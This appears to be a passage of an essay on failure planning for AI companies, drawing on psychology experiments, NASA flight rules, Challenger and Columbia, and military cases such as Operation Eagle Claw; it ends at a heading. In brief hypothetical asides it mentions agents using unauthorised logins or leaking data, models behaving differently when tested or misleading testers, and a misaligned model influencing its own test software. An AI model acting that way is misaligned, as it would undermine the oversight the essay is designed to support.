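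However, some steps are useful in almost any incident, such as cutting off the model's access, saving the logs and telling the people affected. A tired engineer could easily forget to save the logs before restarting a system, and checklists are good at preventing such omissions.

The checklists' benefit to real patients is harder to measure. Teams in a simulation probably expect something to go wrong, but a real crisis interrupts a routine operation. Crises are also rare, so a trial that measured deaths would need very many operations, just as a trial of premortems would need hundreds of releases.

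### Quitting a failing course

Everyone treating a cardiac arrest agrees that they must act, but a company whose model misbehaves can also carry on as before. People tend to stay with a course they have chosen even when it is failing, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. One cause is that they want to justify the original choice, since giving up means admitting a mistake. The tendency is stronger when people made the choice themselves and have already spent time or money on it, as most executives who approve a release have.

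Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies. Two of the most effective were setting a minimum target beforehand, and changing policy if the project missed it, and making a bad outcome less threatening. Suppose a manager decides in January to drop a product unless it has ten thousand customers by June. In June, she only has to compare two numbers, and she can drop the product without first deciding whether her original idea was foolish.

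A limit on a model's behaviour could work the same way. If a company has already agreed to suspend an agent after its third unauthorised login, the person who suspends it is following that agreement rather than criticising whoever approved the release.

The evidence for minimum targets is old and thin, though. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's work. In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues kept as close as they could to the original materials but did not get the original effects. They were testing a different remedy, holding people accountable for how they decide or for how things turn out, so the failure doesn't count directly against minimum targets. It is still a reason not to rely heavily on one study from 1992.

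Most research on escalation uses students, who have little to lose. In 1989, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested two proposed remedies in a working organisation. They found conditional support for having a different person make the later decisions, but no support for reducing the risk that the project would fail. An AI company could apply the first remedy by not letting the executive who approved a release decide alone whether to withdraw it.

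### Whether to plan an action or a review

A failure plan can require staff to suspend a model as soon as the trigger occurs, or to meet and discuss what to do. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) compared these two kinds of response. The researchers gave 183 people at the University of Hamburg a general knowledge test. Each person chose one of three strategies, such as seeing fewer questions at a time, and explained the choice in writing, which tends to make people stick with it.

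Some participants then told themselves that they would work only with the best strategy. Others added a plan for disappointing feedback, either to switch strategy or to think about how things had been going. The researchers made up all the results that participants saw. Halfway through the test, they began preparing a report on the first half while everyone kept working. During the second half, some people saw their results improve and others saw them get worse. They then received the report, which showed mediocre results for the first half.

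The table shows the share who changed strategy after reading the report.

| Recent results | No instruction | Goal only | Plan to switch | Plan to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting worse | 39% | 39% | 58% | 70% |
| Getting better | 32% | 36% | 57% | 35% |

The goal alone made almost no difference. People who had planned to switch did so more often, but they ignored their recent results. Those who had planned to think mostly switched when their results were getting worse and mostly stayed when they were getting better. Each cell had only about 23 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The experiment also cannot show who chose wisely, because the strategies had no real effect on performance.

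Time pressure changed the results in a second experiment. Henderson and colleagues asked 48 people at New York University to imagine commuting to a new job and hearing from their boss that they were often late. Those who had planned to switch their mode of travel rated their likelihood of switching at 4.5 out of 7 with no time limit, and at 6.7 when they had 5.5 seconds to answer. Among those who had planned to think, the ratings were 4.6 without time pressure and 4.1 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each condition had only 12 people, and they rated an imagined choice rather than making a real one.

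If these results carry over to companies, a plan to hold a review would work well when there is time for one, but could fail in the first hour of an incident. A plan to suspend the model would work under pressure, but could shut down a model that was already behaving properly again. A company could combine the two by suspending the model at once and reviewing the decision the next morning. Henderson and colleagues did not test this combination, but it would let the company follow a simple rule when it must act quickly and leave the harder decision to people who have had time to look at the logs. The combination works only where a suspension is easy enough to reverse.

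*Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies, two based on poker, in which people who planned to deliberate at a critical point were less likely to stick with a failing course of action.

Companies make decisions in groups, and groups can also escalate their commitment to a failing project. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (2015), Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer had groups of three students act as a city council building a kindergarten. Each group voted on funding three times as the news about the project got worse. By the last vote, the kindergarten had opened, but there was oil in the sandbox.

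In the first of two experiments, all 39 groups received advice to judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions. Some groups adopted this as a goal, while others made an if-then plan to do it whenever they were "about to make an investment decision". Only the groups with the plan cut their spending after the bad news. In the second experiment, with 46 groups, those with the plan kept their spending steady, while groups that had only the goal of deciding well, or no goal, spent more as the project got worse.

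No group in either experiment cut the funding below what the kindergarten needed to continue. Wieber and colleagues point out that this was reasonable, because nothing in the scenario suggested that the project was doomed. The plans made groups spend more cautiously but never led a group to stop the project, and whether to stop is a company's hardest decision.

### When the situation does not match the plan

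If-then plans are useful because they make a response automatic, but the automatic response can be the wrong one. In the third experiment in *More than planned* (Bieleke et al., 2018), students sorted shapes by pressing keys. Those who had planned their response to one shape recognised it about a tenth of a second faster than the other students. But they made more mistakes when a similar shape needed a different key (9.5% against 5.7%) and when a different-looking shape needed the planned key (16.3% against 9.5%).

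A company could make both mistakes. Staff with a plan for stolen passwords might suspend an agent using a password its owner had given it. They might also overlook an agent that leaked the same data through an email attachment. However, the students reacted in under a second, and an engineer with fifteen minutes has a better chance of noticing that a plan doesn't fit.

Plans can also narrow people's attention when there is no hurry. Masicampo and Baumeister asked 102 students to find the actor Bill Murray's birth year while visiting a series of websites. Students who had planned to look it up on the Internet Movie Database did better than the others when that site appeared, but worse when it did not and they could have used Wikipedia, which was just as good for the task.

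Writing more plans may not solve this. Bieleke and colleagues cite evidence in their review that if-then plans can lose some of their effect when people make several of them or add a "Plan B". That may be less of a problem for a company, whose staff can read the plan instead of having to remember it.

Another solution is to use a broader trigger. In a study of 133 British office workers, some planned for ten specific obstacles to exercise, such as a closed gym, and others planned for any temptation not to exercise. Two months later both groups reported being more active, and the kind of plan made no difference. This is some support for a standing rule to suspend any agent that acts outside its permissions.

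A plan may not help in situations unlike the one it was made for. Researchers put 139 drivers in a simulator and measured how often they sped after being stuck behind a slow vehicle and in two other trying situations. Drivers who had planned for similar situations, such as stationary traffic, sped less than a comparison group, but those who had planned for dissimilar ones, such as a traffic light turning against them, did not. By the same logic, a plan for an agent that borrows a password might help with an agent that borrows an access key, but probably not with a model that misleads its testers.

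A trigger can also be too vague to settle when to act. The Behavioral Scientist gives the example "If I have time, then I will study", which leaves the hardest decision for later. "If the model behaves suspiciously, we will restrict it" has the same fault. Vagueness may also have affected Henderson's quiz. The mediocre report put people at about the 65th percentile, on a scale where the 60th was labelled poor and the 70th moderate. Some of the 42% who had planned to switch but did not may have thought the result was good enough.

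### From one person to a company

In most of these experiments, the person who made the plan also noticed the trigger and carried out the response. At an AI company, a monitoring engineer may notice the trigger, a safety researcher may judge what it means, and an executive may have to approve the response, so a link between trigger and response in one person's memory is not enough. The surgical teams were more like a company because several people shared the work, but they were in one room and all wanted the patient to live. People at a company may disagree about whether to take a model down, and the head of sales may sincerely believe that it should stay up.

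Tabletop exercises are supposed to address this problem by letting people from different departments practise together, but none of these experiments tested one. Arriaga and colleagues used simulation to measure team performance, so their trial cannot show whether simulation practice improves later performance.

The closest evidence comes from the large meta-analysis. According to Chou, plans that people had rehearsed at least once had an average effect of 0.45, compared with 0.33 for unrehearsed plans. But those averages come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. The rehearsal can also be minimal. Wieber's students repeated their plan silently, pictured themselves carrying it out and wrote it down twice. This is weak support for a tabletop exercise that takes ten people an afternoon. A company could get better evidence by giving half its on-call teams an exercise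 and the other half the written plan to read, then running the same unannounced drill with all of them three months later.

Money could be a bigger obstacle to following a plan than coordination. Legrand and colleagues asked 240 students across three experiments to match coloured cards as quickly as possible. One card let them answer sooner but had an unpleasant consequence. When the consequence was a burst of noise, students with an if-then plan chose the card 72% of the time at the start and 70% at the end, while those with only a goal chose it less and less. When the card cost them money, the planners' rate also fell, from 72% to 31%.

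The students were sensible to stop, because answering quickly wasn't worth the loss. But a company that loses revenue for every hour a model is offline will be tempted to do the same, and may be wrong to. The 1989 study by Barton and colleagues suggests giving the decision to someone who did not approve the release. It would also help if that person's bonus did not depend on sales.

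## Failure planning in spaceflight

When NASA plans for failure, its teams are large, its managers have launch dates to meet, and a wrong decision can kill a crew. The experiments lack these conditions. NASA's main tool is the flight rule, an agreement made before launch about what to do if a particular thing goes wrong.

### How a flight rule works

During the Apollo Moon programme, NASA headquarters set the policy for mission rules, and the flight director, who runs a mission from the ground, turned it into guidelines for each flight. Flight controllers then wrote the specific rules for the systems they would monitor. Managers, astronauts and the companies that built the spacecraft reviewed the rules. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) explains that NASA settled questions of authority beforehand because a delay when nobody knows who may act can be as disastrous as the wrong action.

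One of Apollo 11's rules covered the loss of telemetry, the stream of measurements that the lunar lander radioed to Earth. The crew had to abort if they lost it between the start of the powered descent and "low gate", a point shortly before touchdown, but had to land if they lost it after that. The same fault called for opposite responses a few minutes apart, which is hard to work out for the first time during the descent.

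The rule also settled an argument about how much data controllers needed during the descent. Planners had found that at some landing sites the lander would lose contact with Earth between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. Its builders proposed several design changes, but the programme office rejected them because of weight, schedule and cost. The astronauts thought that voice contact was enough, while the controllers wanted constant data and asked the crew to turn the lander to get it. Because the argument took place before the flight, there was time to run simulations, which showed that the controllers could do without constant data as long as they had enough for each decision on whether to continue.

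Apollo missions also had "go/no-go" points, at which controllers decided whether to commit the crew to the next and usually more dangerous phase. Charts listed what had to be working for the crew to continue. If the decision was "no-go", the crew flew an alternative mission or came home. AI companies' release thresholds have a similar purpose.

Work on the rules began about two years before a new programme's first launch. Controllers started drafting the specific rules about six months before each flight and tested them in simulations for the last 90 days. They often found that nobody could follow a rule because there was too little time or the data arrived too late. They rewrote such rules and tested them again, up to the day of launch. NASA's *Apollo 12 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) is dated September 10 and had reached Revision B by October 31.

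By Keyser's count, NASA had analysed about 80% of the problems that arose on Apollo flights and written down a response. Controllers solved the rest with the same reasoning they had used to write the rules. The figure comes from NASA's own retrospective, which doesn't list the problems or show how much worse the crews would have done without rules. It also counts a faulty switch the same as an explosion, so the rules could cover most problems and still miss much of the most serious one. When an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 in 1970, for example, engineers had to work out during the flight how to fit the main spacecraft's square air filters into the lander's round sockets.

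NASA's *Mission Rules* (1969), written for the craft in which astronauts practised lunar landings, says preplanned decisions are meant to reduce "real-time rationalization". Here "rationalization" probably means reasoning under pressure, but it can also mean making excuses for carrying on, the problem Simonson and Staw hoped to solve with minimum targets.

### Reasons, waivers and aborts

By the space shuttle era, NASA was printing the reason for a rule below its condition and action. The *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007), written for a shuttle flight to the International Space Station, does this in a rule about abort modes, the planned ways of ending a flight early. A shuttle in trouble during its climb could return to Florida, land across the Atlantic, circle the Earth once, or enter a lower orbit than planned.

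For 1 minute and 20 seconds of the climb, the shuttle could either turn back or cross the Atlantic. Turning back would heat the shuttle less, which would help if debris had damaged its heat shield, but would also make it more likely to hit its own discarded fuel tank. Engineers had studied the danger from the tank closely but couldn't quantify the danger from a damaged heat shield, so the rule was to cross the Atlantic. A controller who knows this reasoning can tell when the rule no longer fits, which may reduce mistakes like those of Bieleke's students, who applied a plan to the wrong shape.

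Four senior managers approved the general shuttle rules of 1988. Rules for a single flight overrode the general ones as a waiver for that flight only, and staff recorded changes through numbered requests. According to *Mission Control*, a website about the flight controllers' work, the flight director has overall responsibility for every operational decision during a mission. Under NASA's regulations, the astronaut in command answers to the flight director except in an emergency.

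Launch commit criteria are the conditions that must hold before a countdown can continue. The National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules* reproduces a set from 1988. One rule forbade a launch within 30 minutes of lightning less than 10 nautical miles away, unless the weather that produced it had moved away. The weather officer needed "clear and convincing evidence" that conditions were within the limits, so the shuttle did not launch in doubtful cases.

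The same set included a "good sense rule". Even if the weather was within every limit, the weather officer had to report any other hazard, and the launch director could stop the countdown. Exceeding a fixed limit still forced a stop, but this rule also allowed one for hazards nobody had foreseen. An AI company could copy this combination by letting the engineer on duty suspend a model for any reason, but not keep it running past a fixed limit.

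### Apollo 11's computer alarms

Richard Koos's job at NASA was to invent failures for mission controllers to practise on. On July 5, 1969, 11 days before Apollo 11's launch, he set off computer alarm 1201 during a simulated landing. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, couldn't work out what it meant and aborted the landing unnecessarily. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, Koos reprimanded Bales and the flight director, Gene Kranz, and gave the team four more hours of training on alarms the next day.

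Kranz told the controllers to prepare a response to every program alarm. *Apollo 11*, an article reposted on an airline pilots' forum, puts the number at about 40, most of them harmless and about 10 needing judgement. Bales's colleague Jack Garman wrote out the alarms and responses by hand, and according to Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019), someone stapled the sheet into the manual at the last minute. For the difficult alarms, Garman advised continuing if the alarm didn't come too often and nothing else seemed wrong.

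On July 20, a little over five minutes into the real descent, the lander's computer showed a 1202 alarm. Neil Armstrong asked what it meant. Garman checked his list, found that the computer was overloaded, and told Bales that the landing could continue. *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies* reports that the astronaut on the radio passed this on before Kranz had replied. Another 1202 followed in less than a minute, then three more alarms in under 40 seconds. One was a 1201, which Garman recognised as the same type of problem.

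Some of this success came from foresight. The programmers had prepared for overload, so the computer dropped unimportant tasks and kept flying the lander. Adler (1998), in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, recalls that the laboratory had given the lander's powered-flight routines to him and another young engineer while more experienced colleagues worked on the main spacecraft. But mission planners had not expected these alarms in flight, so controllers had no response ready until a rehearsal showed that they needed one.

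The controllers still had to improvise. The list put no number on "too often", and Bales had 10 to 15 seconds to decide whether the alarms had reached that point. Buzz Aldrin noticed that they seemed to come when he called up a particular display, so Houston offered to monitor those figures for him. Although the list left the decision to Bales, it had reduced the alarm code to a question he could answer.

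Luck also helped, because Koos chose an alarm of the type that occurred 15 days later. If he had picked a radio failure, Bales might have aborted the Moon landing, or he might have worked out the answer in time. The case shows that a rehearsal can expose a missing plan and that people can use a new plan almost at once, but not how often either happens.

### A speech for a stranded crew

While the controllers practised, the White House prepared for a failure that NASA could do nothing about. In a memo dated July 18, 1969, the speechwriter William Safire drafted a statement for President Nixon to read if Armstrong and Aldrin could not leave the Moon. Briefly's *NASA Has No Plan to Rescue Lunar Astronauts in Case of Emergency* quotes the statement's line that the two men "know that there is no hope for their recovery". Safire also suggested that Nixon telephone the "widows-to-be" before reading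 it, and that a clergyman follow the form of a burial at sea once NASA ended communications.

Safire's memo has a trigger, an order of events and a message, but nothing that could help the crew. That was reasonable, because no second spacecraft could have reached them. NASA's inspector general found in 2026 that the agency still "does not have the capability to rescue the stranded crew" from the lunar surface, according to Futurism. FOX 13 News reports in *NASA lacks rescue plan for astronauts stranded on moon, federal report says* that NASA now aims for one or two crewed landings in 2028.

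An AI company can usually do more about a failure than Nixon could have done for astronauts stranded on the Moon. A failure plan that consists mainly of a press release therefore probably covers only the easiest part of the company's response.

### Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, advised against launching Challenger in the cold the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas through. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven of its crew died. No abort mode could have saved them, because none could begin while the boosters were burning.

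Gas had eroded O-rings on shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay comparing NASA with AI companies, follows the sociologist Diane Vaughan in describing how managers came to see the damage as an acceptable risk because each flight had survived it. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about one in 100.

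A premortem that evening would have added little, because the engineers had already named the failure. They lacked a limit that everyone had accepted in advance, since NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the booster joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, told the commission that he had objected to the engineers creating one on the eve of a launch. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas the weather officer under the 1988 rules needed clear evidence that a launch was safe.

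The 1988 criteria would have stopped Challenger's final countdown. They prohibited a launch if the air stayed below 37°F (3°C) for more than 30 minutes in a wind of at least 5 knots, or below 47°F in lighter winds. Challenger lifted off at 36°F after a night below freezing. But a written limit doesn't help much if the person under pressure can waive it. In 1985, Mulloy put a formal launch constraint on the O-ring problem, then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last.

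The same essay draws a parallel with Anthropic, which used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence such software, and the essay argues that every release without a disaster makes this kind of shortcut look safer. The comparison is a useful warning, but the evidence differs. NASA had recovered damaged O-rings, while Anthropic had described a way its tests could go wrong.

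### Columbia and the rescue shuttle

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked three times for satellite or telescope pictures of the wing but never got any. The head of the mission management team said there wasn't much anyone could do about foam damage during the flight. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

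Her remark shows how people can easily stop looking for damage to a shuttle if nobody has a way to repair or rescue it, because finding damage then looks pointless. Conversely, engineers at an AI company will probably investigate a model's odd behaviour more readily if they know that a finding would lead to action rather than just an argument.

The accident board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if managers had learned of the damage early. The shuttle Atlantis was already being prepared for a March launch. With staff working around the clock, NASA might have launched it by February 10, and Columbia's crew could have made their supplies last until about February 15. Spacewalkers could also have tried to plug the hole with scraps of metal and a bag of water that would freeze. The board thought the rescue difficult but feasible and the repair far less certain. These plans were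 made in hindsight and relied on early detection, on nothing else going wrong, and on NASA's willingness to expose Atlantis to the same falling foam.

NASA had a failure plan in January 2003. Its *Agency Contingency Action Plan (CAP) for Space Flight Operations (SFO)* (2003) set out who would report a mishap and who would appoint the investigators. If the NASA Administrator and the safety chief declined to appoint a board after a serious accident, the head of the spaceflight office had to do it. This line of authority was well designed, but it applied only to the investigation. Nobody had prepared a repair or a rescue for the two weeks when Columbia was damaged and its crew was still alive.

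Much had changed by 2007. Under that year's rules, the crew inspected the shuttle's nose and wings on the second day of a flight. On the third, the shuttle turned over near the station so that the station's crew could photograph its underside. Managers then put the heat shield into one of four classes, from acceptable to "no-go for deorbit". A shuttle in the worst class had to reach the station, even if this used up the fuel for coming home. If a repair was feasible, it became the mission's highest priority. Meanwhile, the shuttle's crew prepared to shelter on the station and NASA prepared a second shuttle to collect them.

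The rules also settled what to do if two things went wrong at once. If a cabin leak forced the crew to leave orbit before anyone had inspected the heat shield, they would assume the shield was sound, because the leak was the more certain danger. If they already knew the shield could not survive the return, they would not fire the engines to leave orbit, even in an emergency.

During that 2007 flight, one of the station's solar panels tore. An astronaut mended it with improvised wire links while standing on the end of a boom that NASA had added for heat-shield inspections. Equipment prepared for one failure therefore helped with another that no one had planned for. In 2009, a shuttle visiting the Hubble telescope could not have reached the station, so a second shuttle waited on another launch pad. NASA never had to launch a rescue, so the most difficult part of the plan remains unproven.

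### Starliner and Artemis II

NASA's mishap rules assign preparation to every level of the agency. The 2017 edition, since replaced, listed mishap preparedness and contingency plans for headquarters, each centre, and programmes and projects (NASA, 2017). NASA also physically rehearses some of the plans. Kennedy Space Center, for example, has staged a helicopter crash-landing to test new emergency procedures.

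Such plans depend on somebody declaring a mishap. In June 2024, thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station. The crew regained control and docked, and nobody declared a mishap during the flight. NASA's safety panel found that this left staff at NASA and Boeing unsure who had authority and who owned the risk, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The panel recommended that the current mishap requirements, NPR 8621.1D, make a timely declaration mandatory. In February 2026, NASA gave the flight its highest mishap classification because it could have ended much worse (NASA, 2026).

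AI companies are likely to face the same difficulty. When a model does something alarming but harmless, managers can call it an interesting result and not use the incident plan. A company could avoid this by declaring an incident automatically when a log records certain behaviour, and letting managers downgrade it afterwards.

NASA (2025) describes rehearsals for rescuing the crew of Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon and back in 2026. On June 11, 2025, the launch team ran a normal countdown and then declared an abort on the pad. Navy helicopters carried rescuers to a test capsule floating five miles offshore with dummies inside. The next day, rescuers jumped from a transport plane to reach the capsule 12 miles out, as they would if the rocket failed during its climb. The real crew took part from a simulator in Houston. The teams skipped the final helicopter flight that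 day because they had practised similar procedures in March. The account doesn't give the conditions that would have triggered an abort.

A different emergency arose during the flight itself. In *'Cabin leak suspected'*, Dobrijevic (2026) reports the astronaut Victor Glover's recollection that a warning of a possible cabin leak arrived 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. The mission continued, but Glover said everything could have changed if the warning had come five minutes later. That would have left only ten minutes before the burn, and any response that took longer would have been useless.

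### What carries over to AI

People remember these cases because they ended in triumph or disaster. They write less about flight rules that controllers followed on uneventful flights, or about simulations that prepared a team for the wrong failure. Apollo 11 shows that a written list can help in an emergency, and Columbia shows that an organization can have a plan for investigating a disaster without having one for preventing it. We can't estimate from either case how much writing flight rules would reduce an AI company's incidents.

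Selected cases are also easy to oversimplify. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before it had flown the lander with a crew, partly because the lander was late, yet the essay on Apollo and AI claims that NASA skipped no step on the way to the Moon. The essay also claims that the Soviet Union failed because it cut corners, but the Soviet programme had less money and rival design teams too, so its failure can't show how much difference careful testing made.

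Space organisations don't always learn from failure in as orderly a way as Kranz's team did. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten software engineers at a national space research centre. It found that the engineers gathered and shared lessons informally, and that failures recurred when time was short, people left or documents were scattered. The sample is small, and two of the interviewees were co-authors of the paper.

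The analogy is also limited because NASA knew more about its spacecraft, and had more time to prepare, than AI developers do with their models. Apollo's controllers understood the physics of their spacecraft and could list in advance most of the parts that might fail. Developers can't list a model's possible behaviours in that way, and a model, unlike a valve, may act differently when it is being tested. Controllers also had months to rehearse a mission with a known end, whereas AI companies may release models weeks apart, and customers then use them for an open-ended range of tasks.

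Apollo also had a single operator that could tell everyone involved what to do. *Assumption Management in Complex Human Spaceflight* contrasts this with the Artemis programme, in which government agencies, private companies and international partners develop parts on their own timetables. An AI company whose model runs in thousands of customers' systems is more like Artemis than Apollo, but with even less central control.

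In one respect, though, an AI company has an easier task than NASA, because it usually needs only minutes to cut off a model it hosts, while Columbia's crew would have had to wait weeks for another shuttle. Instead of a rescue craft, the company needs something for customers to use while the model is off, such as an older model kept ready to run.

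## Failure planning in defence

Military planners must prepare for accidents, as spacecraft engineers do, but also for an enemy who is trying to make them fail. No list of faults can cover everything such an enemy might do, so planners prepare alternatives to switch to. American doctrine, the official guidance on how the armed forces should operate, calls these alternatives branches and sequels.

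### Branches and sequels

A branch is an option built into a plan in case circumstances change while the plan is under way. A sequel is an operation that follows the current one, and planners prepare different sequels for success, stalemate and defeat. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river by a bridge. One branch is to cross at a ford downstream if the enemy destroys the bridge. One sequel is to advance on the next town if the brigade gets across, and another is to dig in on the near bank if the enemy drives it back.

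A branch needs a decision point, the time or place at which the commander expects to have to choose. Staff find it by working backwards. If the brigade must be across the river by six in the morning and needs five hours to use the ford, the commander has to choose by one. The staff then list the information the commander will need to make the choice, such as whether the bridge is still standing, and assign someone to get it before one.

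An AI company could plan a release the same way. Suppose it intends to extend an agent from fifty customers to everyone on Monday, and its engineers need three days to prepare an older model as a substitute. The company has to decide by Friday whether it will need the substitute, so someone must read the first customers' logs before then.

*Joint Planning*, the US armed forces' planning manual, treats contingency plans as branches and sequels of the broader campaign plans that commanders carry out from day to day. It also drops the separate terms "deliberate" and "crisis action" planning, because both use the same processes. Staff can therefore respond to an emergency with a method they have already practised.

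### Red-team handbooks

The US Army and the UK Ministry of Defence both have handbooks on red teaming, which in military planning includes challenging your own side's plan as well as playing the enemy. The American handbook has a section on premortem analysis. Soldiers can also study red teaming at an Army school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS). They need their command's approval to enrol, according to its *Red Team Handbook*, so a commander who dislikes criticism can choose not to send anyone.

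The British *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) reserves its more formal techniques for complex problems and for staff who have more time. It includes worked examples of the harder techniques, such as the "cone of plausibility", which sets out several possible futures.

A worked example teaches an officer how to use a technique, but finding out whether the technique improves plans requires a comparison like the one with the army cadets. Units also don't necessarily use the techniques in their handbooks. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, argues from doctrine, historical cases and interviews that the US Army underuses red teaming below the level of its generals. Interviews can show that officers value red teaming but can't isolate its effect on operations.

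### Operation Eagle Claw

In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The American rescue attempt the following April is a rare case in which commanders set a numerical limit beforehand, reached it and kept to it. Six senior officers who had taken no part in the mission, led by retired admiral James Holloway, reviewed it in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980).

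The helicopters were to fly nearly 600 nautical miles by night from an aircraft carrier to Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert. C-130 transport planes would meet them there with fuel and the rescue force, which the helicopters would then carry to a hideout. Planners needed five helicopters at the hideout and worked backwards to six at Desert One, seven at launch and eight aboard the carrier.

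All eight helicopters took off on April 24, 1980. About two hours later, one crew saw a warning of possible rotor-blade failure, landed, confirmed the warning and abandoned the helicopter. The others then flew into clouds of suspended dust. A second helicopter lost essential instruments and turned back. Six reached Desert One, between 50 and 85 minutes late, but one of them had a failed hydraulic pump that the crew couldn't repair in time.

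That left five helicopters. The task force commander told Washington that he intended to call off the mission, and President Carter agreed. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter that was moving so another could refuel hit a C-130. The resulting fire killed eight men and injured five. The survivors left in the remaining planes and abandoned the helicopters.

The limit worked as intended. After more than five months of preparation, and with the hostages still captive, commanders could easily have talked themselves into continuing with five helicopters, but they had already decided against it and nobody overrode that decision. Nobody can know how a mission with five would have ended, so the case doesn't show whether the limit saved lives. The review group did think that even six working helicopters might have led to a worse situation, because they had arrived so late.

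The planners had set no limit on lateness and had not defined the minimum visibility the mission needed. The review group would have added firm criteria for both weather and punctuality.

Whether the mission reached the limit also depended on decisions by pilots who did not know how close it was. The pilot who turned back was within 25 minutes of leaving the dust. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known the weather was clear at Desert One, but the crews were keeping radio silence. One more working helicopter would have allowed the mission to proceed. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it agreed to withdraw a model after three serious incidents but let each product team judge its own incident without knowing about the others. A team might act differently if it knew there had already been two.

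The first helicopter's crew followed normal procedure, but that procedure was probably too cautious for this mission. The blades contained pressurised nitrogen, and the warning meant that some of it might have escaped, through a crack or something as minor as a leaky valve. The Navy had sent back 43 blades of this type after such warnings and found cracks in none. Since 1974, the Air Force had let similar helicopters fly for up to five hours after a warning if they kept their speed down. The crew did not have this information, although the same warning had come up in training.

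Eight helicopters left little room for such losses, since the mission needed six. If each had a one-in-five chance of dropping out, independently of the others, at least six would remain about 80% of the time. With ten helicopters, that rises to about 97%. The review group thought, in hindsight, that a planner without other constraints would have asked for at least ten. But the calculation overstates the benefit of spare aircraft, because a dust cloud can affect all of them at once. Backup safeguards for an AI model can likewise fail together if they all rely on the same monitoring software.

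### What the rescuers had not rehearsed

The task force never held a full rehearsal. It practised refuelling with two C-130s and four helicopters about ten days before the mission to check the plan for Desert One. On the night of the mission, four C-130s and six helicopters had their engines running in the dark. The noise made it hard to talk, even by radio, and people were barely recognisable. Some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders or whether those people had the authority to give them.

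The withdrawal plan was for the crews to fly their helicopters back to the carrier if the mission stopped at Desert One, and to protect any secret material. Crews were also supposed to destroy abandoned helicopters with grenades. After the collision, the commander on the ground judged that using explosives near the planes was too dangerous, and three crews had to leave secret material behind. The space shuttle's abort rules, by comparison, covered how the crew would get home as well as when to stop.

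According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, a full rehearsal would probably have exposed the confusion over command, but the reviewers did not think clearer command at Desert One would have changed the outcome. They had the advantage of hindsight, and they warned that even all their proposed changes together could not have guaranteed success. Odom, a military officer on the White House's National Security Council staff, was much harsher in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*. He thought the report understated the command problem, and he noted that the commander at Desert One had received the job too late to plan or rehearse it. Odom also blamed himself for encouraging confidence in the mission after seeing too little of the rehearsals.

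AI companies should likewise rehearse the shutdown itself, because a drill that ends with the decision to shut down would not reveal problems caused by carrying it out. For example, suspending an agent halfway through moving a customer's database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one.

The trouble with dust was partly a failure of foresight, although the task force had information on suspended dust by December 1979. The plan's weather annex eventually included a table of how often it occurred by place and month, but pilots said nobody had told them about it. To preserve secrecy, the weather team had little or no direct contact with the pilots, and an intelligence officer passed messages between them.

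Secrecy also led the planners to decide against having an independent group criticise the plan. They reviewed their own work, and as far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody issued a final written version before the mission. A premortem among the planners alone might have missed the risk of dust, which one that included both pilots and forecasters might have identified. An AI company that keeps a release secret from most of its staff should therefore think carefully about whom it leaves out of its premortem.

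### Eisenhower's note

Before the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, General Dwight Eisenhower wrote a short statement to use if they failed. The *"In Case of Failure" Message* (Eisenhower, 1944) announces that the landings have not gained "a satisfactory foothold" and that he has withdrawn the troops. It praises the men and ends: "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone."

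According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *"In case of failure" message*, a transcript with notes, Eisenhower first wrote that "the troops have been withdrawn", then changed the phrase to say that he had withdrawn them. He misdated the note July 5 and put it in his wallet. When he showed it to an aide on July 11, he said he had written a similar note before every amphibious operation of the war and torn up the others.

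Eisenhower's note is a good model for the message in a failure plan because it states the failure in its first sentence and names the person responsible. An executive who has already written such a message may find failure less threatening and so withdraw a product more readily, which would be consistent with Simonson and Staw's findings. But Eisenhower kept the note private, so it could not have reassured a subordinate who was afraid of being blamed.

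It contains almost nothing else that a failure plan needs. It doesn't define a satisfactory foothold or set a deadline for gaining one. It describes the withdrawal as already complete and doesn't explain how to get men off a beach under fire.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

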